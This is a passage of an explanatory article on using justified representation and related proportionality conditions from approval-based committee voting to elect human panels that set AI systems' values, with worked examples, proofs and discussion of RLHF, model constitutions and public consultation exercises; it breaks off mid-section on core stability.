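# Justified representation and the choice of human panels that set an AI system's values

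## What is decided when a panel is chosen to set an AI system's values?

Justified representation is a condition on the outcome of an election that fills several seats. Each voter submits a list of acceptable candidates. The condition requires, roughly, that if a group of voters is large enough to deserve a seat and its members agree on at least one candidate, the group is not left without a representative. This could matter for artificial intelligence because companies ask a small number of people how an AI system ought to behave, and the answers shape how the system behaves for far more people. A developer could let the people affected vote on who gets asked, and use justified representation to test the result. Whether that test is sensible depends on what the panel is there to do.

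### How human judgements get into a model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text from a huge body of human writing. Without further training, it tends to reproduce whatever that writing contained, including abuse and prejudice. Developers therefore train it again on human judgements, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

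In the basic version, which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, people known as annotators or raters read a prompt with two possible responses and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, typically a second neural network, which gives any response $y$ a score $r(y)$. The usual link between scores and choices, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give it in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, is

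$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where the left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. Equal scores mean an even split; a lead of 2 points means that about 88% of choices should go to the higher-scoring response. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Finally the developer trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

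Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on annotators' judgements has to generalise from the responses people judged to ones nobody judged, from a curated set of prompts to all other prompts, and from the sampled annotators to the wider population of users. The choice of panel affects the last of these, which standard practice hardly treats as a problem. The usual method assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting answers are noisy readings of one shared truth. If that were right, it would matter only whether the panel's members were careful, not who they were. But where people really disagree about what a good answer is, fitting a single set of scores resolves the disagreement in a way that depends on whose answers were included.

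Human judgement also enters through written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, people write a list of principles (the "constitution"). A language model drafts an answer and revises it repeatedly, each time to fit one of the principles. A feedback model then compares pairs of answers using some of the principles, and its preferences replace human choices in training the reward model. Conitzer and colleagues note that the method's inventors put their first list together "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

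Such documents have since become central to the leading companies' work. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values Anthropic intends its model Claude to have and write that the document has a "crucial role" in training. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). A document of this kind still leaves open whose judgement counts. As Halpern and colleagues remark, a constitution is itself produced by combining people's preferences, over principles instead of responses.

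Neither channel can involve many people. Careful annotation is expensive, and the possible prompts and responses are practically unlimited, so even a large workforce covers very few of them. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast this with an ordinary election, where theorists usually assume that the list of options is fixed and every voter's ballot covers all of them. In RLHF, each evaluator sees only a few options, each option is seen by only a few evaluators, and there is no guarantee about which evaluators see which options. Written principles need fewer judgements, but people have to read, argue over and redraft them, which is also work for a small group.

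### Who gets asked now

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is a well-documented example of a company consulting the public. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write their reasons in their own language. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, chosen because the ideal behaviour was open to dispute, and ranked four responses to each prompt. OpenAI then compared these rankings with those of a model instructed to apply its Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers used the disagreements to propose amendments to the Model Spec, and after internal review OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. The limitations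 it lists include the small size of the pool relative to the world's population and the bias introduced by requiring English.

Even with a thousand participants, few people may judge each prompt. In the follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published criteria that the same participants had written and rated for what a good response to each prompt should do or avoid. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts, with about 17 participants for each. If prompts were assigned at random, a viewpoint held by one participant in twenty would have had, on average, less than one holder among the people assigned to each prompt. The researchers also released a condensed version with at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and they acknowledge that it often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in the pool.

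Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, lists five people as authors, together with several Claude models and "many other contributors". In May 2026, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described Anthropic's dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these dialogues might inform the constitution's content. The participants are invited advisers who were not sampled from a population, and Anthropic does not present them as anyone's delegates.

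The people affected did not choose who would answer for them in either company's exercise. It is also unclear who those people are. In *Who is the public?*, a write-up of a workshop on public feedback for AI, Dai (2026) distinguishes a system's users, the participants in paid studies and polls, and anyone who chooses to file a report. Each group is skewed in its own way. Dai notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. The workshop's attendees could not say how that affects who takes part.

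### Sampling a panel or electing one

Conitzer and colleagues start from a stakeholder population, which is everyone whom the AI system will affect and whose preferences would ideally count. Some stakeholders, such as small children and animals, cannot easily state their preferences and might need others to represent them. Asking everyone is infeasible, so a developer has to pick a smaller group, and the paper describes two main ways to do this.

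One approach is for the developer to sample, looking for a subset of people representative enough that training on their feedback would give a result close to training on everyone's. Relevant work includes research on citizens' assemblies, whose members are usually drawn by lot, and the statistics of stratified sampling, which divides the population into known categories and draws from each.

The other is to let stakeholders vote for their representatives, using a voting rule designed to elect proportionally representative assemblies. Conitzer and colleagues also mention a variant in which stakeholders delegate their vote to a person of their choice, who may delegate it again.

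The routes require different information. Stratified sampling requires knowing which categories matter (age, country, religion) and how many people fall into each, and it assumes that a person's category is a fair guide to their views. A vote needs no categories, because stakeholders indicate whom they would accept and the groups emerge from the ballots. However, stakeholders have to know something about the candidates. Justified representation belongs with the voting route because it takes ballots as its input, though anyone who has the ballots can use it to check a panel chosen by any method.

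### What the panel is for

A developer's reason for caring about representation depends on the panel's job. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators might play and argues that published training pipelines mix them up.

In the role Coyne calls *extension*, annotators stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case themselves. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the clearest example. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own answers as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. A good panel for this role answers as the designers would, so a member who keeps dissenting is making mistakes, and no social group has a claim to be represented.

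In the *evidence* role, annotators tell the designers something they could not find out alone. Who should be on the panel depends on what the evidence is about. For the correct dose of a medicine, the panel should consist of people who know about medicines. For the harms a system might do, it needs people placed to notice them. Coyne argues that this calls for a diverse panel more than a proportional one, because a group making up 2% of the population may see a danger that the other 98% miss. When the evidence is about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive, the default is to sample the community in proportion, as a pollster would.

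In the *authority* role, the panel's answer gives designers a reason to act because of who its members are, whether or not the answer matches some independent truth. Coyne compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature". A lone annotator lacks this authority, but a group might have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers agree, at least implicitly, to treat its decisions as binding. Screening members for agreement with the designers would destroy the independence that the panel's authority depends on.

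A demand for proportional representation fits the authority role best. Evidence about community views wants proportion too, so the fit is not exclusive, but there proportion is a means to an accurate estimate. A pollster who ends up with too few rural respondents can give their answers more weight, or replace the whole sample with a few people who are unusually good at reading public opinion. With authority there is no outside quantity to estimate, and the panel's composition is most of what it has to show for itself. People who find that nobody on the panel speaks for them can then object to being bound by it, and no statistical correction answers that. (Coyne does allow that leaving a group out of an evidence panel can also wrong its members, apart from any loss of accuracy.)

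Coyne's authoritative panel is sampled, though. Coyne relies on philosophers who favour choosing legislators by lot, and concedes that nobody voted for the annotators. An elected panel's claim to authority would be closer to that of an ordinary parliament, because stakeholders would have said whom they accept. That seems at least as good a basis, but it extends Coyne's argument and would need its own defence, particularly where few stakeholders vote.

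Authority does not suit every question. Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone mainly to its designers, and would use evidence about facts to judge the accuracy of medical advice and evidence about community standards to judge offensiveness. Coyne's example of a question for authority is political controversy, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne thinks democratic input matters in deciding whether the system should decline. The case for an elected panel therefore covers only part of what annotators do, mostly questions on which reasonable people continue to disagree and no independent standard settles the answer.

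OpenAI's exercise is hard to classify by this measure. OpenAI names greater legitimacy as a key goal, which suggests that the participants have authority. But its own reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, which makes the participants sources of evidence. Coyne warns about developers who advertise a panel's authority but keep the decisions themselves, and so appear to give up responsibility they still have. This criticism does not really apply to OpenAI, because it was open about its internal review. It would apply to a company that chose its panel in a scrupulously proportional election and then overruled the panel whenever it liked.

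### Four meanings of a fair panel

People who agree that a panel should have authority can still mean different things by calling it fair. They may mean that everyone had an equal chance to serve. Fairness in this sense is a property of the selection procedure, so a lottery over the whole population is fair even if it happens to seat five people from the same faction.

They may instead mean that every sizeable group has someone on the panel. This depends on who the members are, regardless of how they were chosen. Justified representation makes this idea precise by defining "sizeable" and "group" exactly. On a more demanding reading, groups get seats in proportion to their size, so a group twice as large gets about twice as many. Most people mean this when they speak of a proportional parliament.

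Or they may mean that each group's influence on the finished system's behaviour matches its size. Seats do not guarantee this. Suppose three of five panel members agree on every question, and the developer trains on the majority's answer each time. The other two hold 40% of the seats but have no influence on the result. A developer can also give an under-seated group more influence than its seats would by weighting its answers more heavily. Coyne thinks this may be advisable under both the evidence and authority roles when a majority and a minority differ sharply.

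### Ballots, seats and the quota

Electing a panel adds a vote before the one in RLHF, and the annotators have a different role in each. Social choice theorists who analyse RLHF usually treat the annotators as voters and the model's responses as the options. When a panel is elected, the stakeholders are the voters and the annotators are the candidates. This election is much closer to the textbook case than RLHF is, because the list of candidates is finite, everyone can see it in advance, and each voter can in principle consider every name on it.

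A panel of $k$ raters, which the voting literature calls a committee, is chosen from $m$ candidates to represent $n$ stakeholders. Each stakeholder casts an approval ballot, the set of candidates they would accept as a representative. Stakeholders may approve one candidate, several or all of them, and do not rank them. Conitzer and colleagues list approval votes among the formats people could use to give feedback on a model's behaviour, but here stakeholders vote on candidate raters. The quota is $n/k$, the number of stakeholders per seat if the seats are divided equally over the population.

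For example, a developer might want a panel of five to decide how a chatbot should handle political controversy. The 100 stakeholders fall into three camps, and fifteen people, five from each camp, are willing to serve as raters.

| Camp | Stakeholders | Candidates whom each stakeholder approves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | the five from camp A |
| B | 30 | the five from camp B |
| C | 20 | the five from camp C |

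No stakeholder approves anyone from another camp. With $n = 100$ stakeholders and $k = 5$ seats, the quota is 20 stakeholders per seat. There are 3,003 ways to choose five raters from the fifteen.

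## What does justified representation require, and can it always be met?

In the three-camp example, all five panel members could come from camp A, leaving half of the stakeholders with nobody they accept. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposed justified representation (JR) as a minimum standard that excludes such panels.

### The definition and a quicker test

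Let $A_i$ be the approval ballot of voter $i$, and let $W$ be a panel of $k$ members. The panel provides justified representation if there is no set of voters $N^*$ for which all of the following hold:

$$|N^*| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad \bigcap_{i \in N^*} A_i \neq \emptyset, \qquad A_i \cap W = \emptyset \ \text{ for every } i \in N^*.$$

Social choice theorists call a group *cohesive* when all its members approve a common candidate. A panel fails justified representation if some cohesive group reaches the quota but none of its members approves anyone on the panel.

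Only one member of the group has to approve someone on the panel, and that panelist need not be the candidate the members have in common. The condition protects more than that one member, though, because it applies to every group of at least 20 people, the quota, who share a candidate. In a group of forty, if one member is represented, the other thirty-nine still form such a group, so one of them must also approve someone on the panel. Repeating this argument shows that at most 19 of any candidate's supporters can go unrepresented.

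This gives a simpler way to check a panel. For each candidate $c$ outside the panel, count the voters who approve $c$ and nobody on the panel:

$$s(c) = \big|\{\, i : c \in A_i \ \text{and}\ A_i \cap W = \emptyset \,\}\big|.$$

The panel satisfies JR exactly when $s(c) < n/k$ for every such candidate.

The two versions are equivalent. If $s(c) \ge n/k$ for some candidate $c$, the voters counted in $s(c)$ form a group that the definition forbids, because there are at least $n/k$ of them, they all approve $c$, and none of them approves a panel member. Conversely, if a forbidden group exists, its members all approve some candidate $c$, who cannot be on the panel because no member approves anyone on it. Every member therefore counts toward $s(c)$, and since the group has at least $n/k$ members, $s(c) \ge n/k$.

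Checking a panel this way is fast. A hundred stakeholders form about $5 \times 10^{20}$ groups of 20, far too many to inspect one by one, but the test needs only ten counts, one for each candidate left off the panel. Anyone with the ballots can therefore verify a developer's claim that a panel satisfies JR. Brill and Peters (2023), in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, treat this kind of checkability as important in its own right, and some stronger versions of JR lack it.

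### Why the condition does not protect every member

Aziz and colleagues showed that it is sometimes impossible to give every member of a large cohesive group a representative, although requiring this may seem more natural. Their example has nine voters, four candidates and three seats, so the quota is three voters.

| Voters | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a |
| 3 | a, b |
| 4 | b |
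| 5 | b, c |
| 6 | c |
| 7 | c, d |
| 8 and 9 | d |

Each candidate has exactly three supporters, at least one of whom approves nobody else. Giving every supporter a representative would therefore take all four candidates, and there are only three seats. Electing a, b and c still satisfies JR. Voter 7 supports d but also approves c, so only two of d's supporters, voters 8 and 9, have no representative, which is below the quota.

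### Why a qualifying panel always exists

Aziz and colleagues proved that, for every set of ballots and every panel size, at least one panel satisfies justified representation. Their proof uses a simple procedure for finding one.

A voter is *covered* once the panel includes someone they approve. One procedure starts with an empty panel and repeatedly adds the candidate with the most uncovered supporters. *Justifying Groups in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2021) uses a version that stops as soon as no candidate has at least $n/k$ uncovered supporters. The people chosen by then already satisfy justified representation.

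It remains to show that the procedure stops before it runs out of seats. While it is running, some candidate has at least $n/k$ uncovered supporters. The procedure picks the candidate with the most, so each pick covers at least $n/k$ new voters. No voter becomes newly covered twice. After $k$ picks the panel would therefore cover at least

$$k \cdot \frac{n}{k} = n$$

voters, which is everyone, and nobody would be left to form a group with a claim. The procedure needs at most $k$ picks. If it stops earlier, the developer can fill the remaining seats with anyone at all, because adding a person to the panel can never turn a covered voter into an uncovered one.

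In the three-camp example it runs as follows.

| Pick | Uncovered supporters of each A, B and C candidate | Chosen from | Stakeholders covered afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 30, 20 | camp A | 50 |
| 2 | 0, 30, 20 | camp B | 80 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 20 | camp C | 100 |

After three picks everyone has a representative, and two of the five seats are still free. Elkind and colleagues call a set like these three people a *justifying group* because it meets the condition for a panel of five with fewer than five members. JR doesn't restrict who fills the two free seats, which could both go to camp A, both to camp C, or one to each.

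Some elections leave no free seats. If the 100 stakeholders formed five camps of 20, each with its own candidates, every camp would reach the quota and every seat would be needed. The procedure also sometimes uses more seats than necessary, as in this small case of a construction by Elkind and colleagues. Suppose there are nine voters and three seats, so the quota is again 3. Two voters approve only a, two approve only b, one approves a and c, one approves b and c, and the last three each approve a different person whom nobody else supports. Candidates a and b have three supporters each and c has two, so the procedure picks a and then b. But c alone would have been enough, because it covers one supporter of a and one of b, leaving each with only two uncovered supporters. The extra seat hardly matters to a developer who only wants a qualifying panel, but it matters more to someone who wants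 as many free seats as possible for other purposes, such as balancing the panel by age or language.

### Which voting rules guarantee it

Whether a panel satisfies JR depends on the ballots. A voting rule satisfies JR if the panel it elects satisfies JR for every possible set of ballots.

Approval voting, the most obvious rule, does not guarantee justified representation. It counts the approvals for each candidate and seats the $k$ candidates with the most. Several professional societies, including the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, use it. In the three-camp example, camp A's candidates have the most approvals and take all five seats. The test then gives a count of 30 for every B candidate and 20 for every C candidate. Both counts reach the quota of 20, so the panel fails the test for both camps. Camp C's count of exactly 20 is enough because the definition requires "at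 least" the quota.

Approval voting fails here because the 50 people who approve the A candidates keep their full weight for every later seat, even though they all have a representative once the first A candidate wins a seat. Aziz and colleagues show that approval voting can fail for every panel size of three or more. With two seats, it can fail only when candidates tie.

The Chamberlin–Courant rule avoids this by choosing the panel with the greatest coverage, so that a voter counts once however many members they approve. This rule always satisfies JR. Suppose a panel with the greatest coverage violated JR. Some outside candidate $c$ would then have at least $n/k$ uncovered supporters, so the panel would cover at most $n - n/k$ voters. Removing a member uncovers only the voters who approve that member and no other, so no voter is counted in two members' losses. The losses from removing each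 of the $k$ members therefore add up to at most $n - n/k$, and removing at least one of the members would uncover fewer than $n/k$ voters. Replacing that member with $c$ would increase coverage, which contradicts the assumption that the panel already had the greatest coverage.

Proportional approval voting (PAV), which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 1890s, gives further representatives some value, but less each time. A voter who approves $j$ members of the panel adds

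$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{j}$$

to its score, and the rule elects the panel with the highest total. Aziz and colleagues prove that it satisfies JR with much the same swap. If one of a voter's $j$ representatives left, that voter's contribution would fall by $1/j$, so the possible losses over all $j$ of them come to exactly 1. The panel's weakest member must again be worth less than $n/k$, while an outsider with $n/k$ uncovered supporters would add at least $n/k$.

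The two rules treat the free seats in the example differently. Chamberlin–Courant gives the same score to every panel with someone from each camp, since each covers 100 people. Under PAV, a panel with three members from A and one each from B and C scores about 141.7, while a panel with two from A, two from B and one from C scores 140. Five from A would score about 114.

Some other rules satisfy justified representation and some don't, and it isn't obvious from their descriptions which do. The table combines results from Aziz and colleagues with those in Lackner and Skowron's 2020 survey, *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*.

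| Rule | How it chooses the panel | Guarantees JR? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | Seats the candidates with the most approvals | No |
| Satisfaction approval voting | Splits one point per voter equally among the candidates they approve, and seats those with the most points | No |
| Minimax approval voting | Minimises the panel's worst mismatch with any single ballot | No |
| Sequential PAV | Fills one seat at a time, each time with the candidate who raises the PAV score most | Up to five seats |
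| PAV | Elects the panel with the highest PAV score | Yes |
| Chamberlin–Courant | Elects the panel with the greatest coverage | Yes |
| Greedy procedure | Adds the candidate with the most uncovered supporters, one seat at a time | Yes |
| Monroe | Assigns each member a roughly equal share of the voters, and maximises the number assigned to someone they approve | Yes |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | Pays all voters a steady, equal income, and seats a candidate once the supporters can jointly afford a price of 1 | Yes |
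| Method of Equal Shares | Gives each voter $k/n$ at the start, and lets supporters buy candidates at a price of 1, sharing the cost as evenly as possible | Yes |

Sequential PAV can fail justified representation, even though Thiele offered it as a practical approximation to a rule that always satisfies it. Aziz and colleagues construct an election with 1,199 voters and ten seats, in which 120 voters approve one candidate and nobody else. The quota is 119.9, so justified representation requires that their candidate win a seat. But ten other candidates have overlapping supporters, and each still has a discounted score of at least 120.5 when it is chosen. Those ten fill every seat, leaving the 120 voters unrepresented. The margin is tiny and the ballots are contrived, so this failure may be rare in practice. Still, a developer who wants a guarantee cannot rely on the rule for a panel of six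 or more.

Approximations are useful partly because they save computing time. Finding the winning panel under Chamberlin–Courant, PAV or Monroe is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for every large election. The greedy procedure, Phragmén's sequential rule and the Method of Equal Shares are all fast. The difference doesn't matter when choosing a panel of five from fifteen candidates, because a computer can score all 3,003 possible panels almost instantly.

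### Why a quota's worth of voters deserves a seat

The proofs show that JR is achievable, not that it is the right standard. Aziz and colleagues explain the quota with the intuition that each group of $n/k$ voters "deserves" (their quotation marks) a representative.

If $n$ people have equal claims to $k$ seats, each has a claim to $k/n$ of a seat, so it takes $n/k$ of them to claim a whole one. The Method of Equal Shares gives each person this share as a budget to spend on candidates, who each cost 1. In the three-camp example, each stakeholder receives $5/100 = 0.05$, so 20 of them can together pay for a candidate. The rule satisfies JR because it stops filling seats only when no remaining candidate's supporters can afford the price. If 20 people agreed on a candidate and had no representative, they would have spent nothing and could still pay the full price, so the rule would not have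 stopped.

Aziz and colleagues also interpret JR in terms of stability. A panel satisfies JR exactly when no group of $n/k$ voters could make all its members better off by withdrawing and using its share to appoint one person of its own. Voters count as better off when they have more representatives they approve of. Given a panel of five people from camp A, the 20 people in camp C would withdraw. The people affected by an AI system usually can't withdraw in this way, so the argument is better read as a test of whether a group is getting less than its share than as a prediction that anyone will leave.

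Both readings assume that every stakeholder counts equally. That suits a panel that exercises authority on behalf of a population, but it suits other panels less well. Lackner and Skowron remark that a deliberative group might need as many different opinions as possible, with no extra weight for popular ones, and that judges shortlisting candidates for a prize may simply want the best. A developer who believes that some stakeholders have much more at risk than others would also have to give up equal shares, or at least argue for different ones.

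The exact group size required for protection is also a choice. The threshold $n/k$ is called the Hare quota. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, examine a smaller alternative, the Droop quota, which Australia, Ireland and Malta use in national elections with ranked ballots. It is the smallest whole number greater than $n/(k+1)$, which is 17 in the three-camp example. With one seat, the Hare version of JR protects a group only if it contains every voter, whereas the Droop version protects any majority that agrees on a candidate.

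The choice of quota can decide whether a sizeable minority is entitled to representation. Lackner and Skowron describe an election with 100 voters and three seats in which 66 voters approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. They regard a, b and d as a more proportional panel than a, b and c. But a panel of a, b and c satisfies JR under the Hare quota of $33\tfrac{1}{3}$, because the 33 supporters of d fall just short of it. The same panel would fail JR under the Droop quota of 26, which d's supporters exceed.

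Justified representation can still always be met at this lower quota. Suppose the greedy procedure fills five seats in an election with 100 voters. If each pick covers at least 17 new voters, at most 15 are left uncovered, too few to make a claim. If some pick covers fewer than 17, no candidate had 17 uncovered supporters by that stage, so again no uncovered group can make a claim. The quota cannot go much lower, though. With 102 stakeholders in six separate camps of 17, a threshold of 17 would create six claims to five seats. The Hare quota is therefore higher than it needs to be, and its main attractions are its simple arithmetic and its place as the usual convention in research on approval ballots.

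### Why the group must agree on a candidate

A group's size alone cannot entitle it to a representative. Suppose that each of the 100 stakeholders approved one person and no two approved the same one. Any five-member panel would leave 95 stakeholders without a representative, so no panel could satisfy every group of 20. If a group must also agree on a candidate, a single seat could fully meet its claim, because electing that candidate would give every member a representative.

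The requirement also extends a principle that is uncontroversial in simpler elections. Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, write that the reasons for preferring one definition of proportionality to another remain poorly understood. But they identify a widely accepted benchmark for elections where candidates belong to separate parties and each voter approves everyone in a single party. In such an election, a party with 31% of the voters should get at least three of ten seats, if it has three candidates. The three-camp example has this form. JR keeps only the guarantee of one seat for a party that reaches the quota, and extends it to overlapping ballots by treating a cohesive group much like a party.

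Voters can share interests without approving the same candidate. Brill and Peters object that definitions based on cohesive groups guarantee little or nothing to groups that almost agree. Their objection applies mainly to the stronger versions of JR, which guarantee several seats to groups that agree on several candidates, and their proposed fix doesn't change the condition for a single seat. But a milder form of the problem affects JR too. If ten members of camp C approved only one of its candidates and the other ten approved only another, neither candidate would have more than ten supporters. A panel drawn entirely from camps A and B would then still satisfy JR, even if all 20 members of camp C wanted the same behaviour from the chatbot.

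## What can a panel that satisfies justified representation still get wrong?

Justified representation rules out one kind of failure, in which at least $n/k$ people all approve the same candidate but none of them approves anyone on the panel. A panel can fail people in other ways, and researchers have proposed stronger conditions that prevent some of these failures.

### A large group can end up with one seat

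In the three-camp example, a panel with one member from camp A, three from camp B and one from camp C satisfies JR, because every stakeholder approves someone on it. But camp A, with half of the population, has one seat, while camp B, with 30%, has three. If the panel decides by majority vote, camp B wins whenever its three members agree.

Aziz and colleagues give a more lopsided case with 100 voters and three seats. Ninety-eight voters approve a and b, one approves only c, and one approves only d. The greedy procedure picks a first. All of b's supporters are then represented, but c and d each have one unrepresented supporter, so c and d take the other two seats. This panel satisfies JR, which doesn't distinguish between voters with one representative and voters with several. Aziz and colleagues think that in many settings it would be more reasonable to elect both a and b.

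### One person's representative can cancel a whole group's claim

Suppose that one of camp C's 20 members also approves a candidate from camp A, and that the panel consists of this candidate, two other A candidates and two B candidates. Each C candidate now has only 19 supporters without a representative, one short of the quota, so the panel satisfies JR. Those 19 people agree with one another completely, but they lost their claim to a representative because the twentieth member approved one more candidate.

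The obvious fix is to require that every member of a cohesive group that reaches the quota has a representative. Aziz and colleagues call this semi-strong JR, and their nine-voter election shows that it is sometimes impossible. A developer could still aim for it where the ballots allow. In *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues (2026) tested real and synthetic elections and found that a panel meeting this standard often exists. To find the best available panel, they take every candidate with at least a quota of supporters and count how many of these candidates have all their supporters represented. Deciding whether any panel can reach a given count is NP-complete, and a panel with the highest count may still leave another cohesive group with no representative at all, and so fail ordinary JR.

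Full coverage of these groups can also take seats away from larger ones. With eight voters and four seats, the quota is two. Suppose voters 1 to 4 all approve a and b. Voter 5 approves c, d and e, while voter 6 approves only c, voter 7 only d, and voter 8 only e. Each of c, d and e has two supporters, which meets the quota, and one of the two approves nobody else. Semi-strong JR therefore requires all three, which leaves one seat for voters 1 to 4, half of the electorate. *Individual Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2021) uses a conflict of this kind to prove that semi-strong JR is incompatible with giving large groups their share of seats.

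### People who want the same thing may share no candidate

Camp C loses its claim to a seat if its 20 members split their support between two candidates, and the more they split it, the further they fall short. If only four members approve each of the five C candidates, every candidate is far below the quota of 20, and a panel drawn entirely from camps A and B passes the test easily. The members may have split only because they know different candidates. JR gives an advantage to groups that can coordinate, since the same 20 people would have had a claim to a seat if they had agreed beforehand to approve the same person.

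### Groups below the quota have no claim

If camp C had 19 members and camp B had 31, JR would allow a panel with nobody from camp C, however united its members were. Using the Droop quota of 17 would guarantee camp C representation, but a camp of 16 would still have no guarantee.

Much smaller groups fall far short of either threshold. Suppose five of the 100 stakeholders belong to a minority whose legal status is the subject of the political controversy, so the chatbot's answers affect them far more than anyone else. Even if all five approve the same candidate, they have no claim under the Hare or Droop quota until the panel grows to 20 members. A developer could instead count their ballots more than once. Four votes each would not be enough, because the extra votes also raise the quota. The total would be 115 and the quota 23, but the five people would have only 20 votes. With five votes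 each, they would have 25 votes against a quota of 24. The calculation is the same as if each vote came from a separate person, but the developer would need to defend the weights to the other 95.

Shortfalls can also add up across groups. Suppose there are five groups of 19 people, each united behind its own candidate, and five more people who each approve a candidate nobody else supports. A panel of the five candidates with one supporter each satisfies JR, because no excluded candidate has more than 19 supporters. That panel represents five of the 100 people, while a panel of the other five candidates would represent 95. PAV and Chamberlin–Courant would both elect the five popular candidates here, so the example supports using a good voting rule rather than relying on the JR test alone.

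### Conditions that promise more than one seat

To deal with the problem of size, Aziz and colleagues scale the claim up. If one quota of voters who agree on one candidate deserves one representative, then $\ell$ quotas of voters who agree on $\ell$ candidates should deserve $\ell$. Such a group $N'$ satisfies

$$|N'| \ge \ell\,\frac{n}{k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big|\bigcap_{i\in N'}A_i\Big| \ge \ell .$$

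Two common definitions state what the group is then owed. *Proportional justified representation* (PJR) requires the panel to contain at least $\ell$ people whom someone in the group approves, though not necessarily the same someone for each. *Extended justified representation* (EJR) requires at least one person in the group to approve at least $\ell$ panel members. EJR implies PJR, and for $\ell=1$ both reduce to JR.

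Camp A has 50 members, more than two quotas (40), and they agree on five candidates. EJR therefore requires some member of camp A to have two representatives. Since that person approves only A candidates, at least two of them must be on the panel, which excludes the panel with three members from camp B. Camp A would need 60 members to be guaranteed a third seat. Camps B and C are guaranteed one seat each, which leaves one seat that can go to any camp. PJR gives the same result here.

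This matches the benchmark that Dong and Peters use for separate parties, which rounds each party's share of the seats down. The rounding can matter a great deal on a small panel. If two camps of 59 and 41 people share five seats, each camp has at least two quotas but fewer than three, so EJR allows the smaller camp to take three seats. Casey and Elkind define a version of EJR with the Droop quota, under which a group is owed $\ell$ seats if it has more than $\ell n/(k+1)$ members, and show that this version can also always be met. Under it, the camp of 59 must get three seats because it has more than $3 \times 100/6 = 50$ members.

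PJR and EJR differ when ballots overlap. Another election from Aziz and colleagues has eight voters and four seats, so the quota is again two.

| Voters | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄ respectively |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄ respectively, and also a and b |

Electing c₁ to c₄ gives every voter exactly one representative. Voters 5 to 8 make up two quotas and all approve both a and b. The panel satisfies PJR because these voters approve all four members between them, but it violates EJR because no single voter in the group approves two. The smallest change that satisfies EJR is to replace one of the four, say c₄, with a. Voters 5, 6 and 7 then have two representatives each, but voter 4 has none. A developer whose priority is that every voter has a representative has a reason to prefer PJR here, even though EJR is the stronger condition.

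### Groups that agree on less

Both conditions require a large group to agree on several candidates, which real voters may rarely do. Suppose that everyone in camp A approves a₁, 32 of them also approve a₂, the other 18 also approve a₃, and none of them approves anyone else. A panel of a₂, three B candidates and one C candidate again gives half of the population one seat. It still satisfies JR, because only 18 of a₁'s supporters have no representative, and EJR, because no 40 people share two candidates.

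Brill and Peters propose a stronger condition, EJR+, which requires agreement on only one candidate who is not on the panel. For every such candidate $c$ and every $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, the panel must satisfy

$$\big|\{\,i : c\in A_i \ \text{and}\ |A_i\cap W|<\ell\,\}\big| \;<\; \ell\,\frac{n}{k}.$$

With $\ell=1$, this condition is the quick test for JR. With $\ell=2$, it limits the number of $c$'s supporters who have fewer than two representatives. In the example, all 50 supporters of a₁ have fewer than two, more than the limit of 40, so the panel fails. Replacing one of the B candidates with a₁ makes the panel pass. A parallel change to PJR gives PJR+, which the original panel also fails.

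In the same example, a panel can stop satisfying PJR and EJR because one of its members gains support. Suppose that the 18 people who approve a₁ and a₃ come to approve a₂ as well, so that a₂, who is on the panel, gains 18 supporters. All 50 people now approve both a₁ and a₂, so they are owed two seats, and the panel that used to satisfy PJR and EJR violates both. Dong and Peters consider monotonicity a basic requirement: extra approvals for panel members should never make a proportional panel count as disproportional. PJR+ and EJR+ meet this requirement.

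### Core stability

A group can also have a reasonable complaint when no excluded candidate has the support of all its members. Aziz and colleagues describe an election with 20 voters and ten seats, so the quota is two voters.

| Voters | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | x₁, y |
| 4, 5, 6 | x₁, z |
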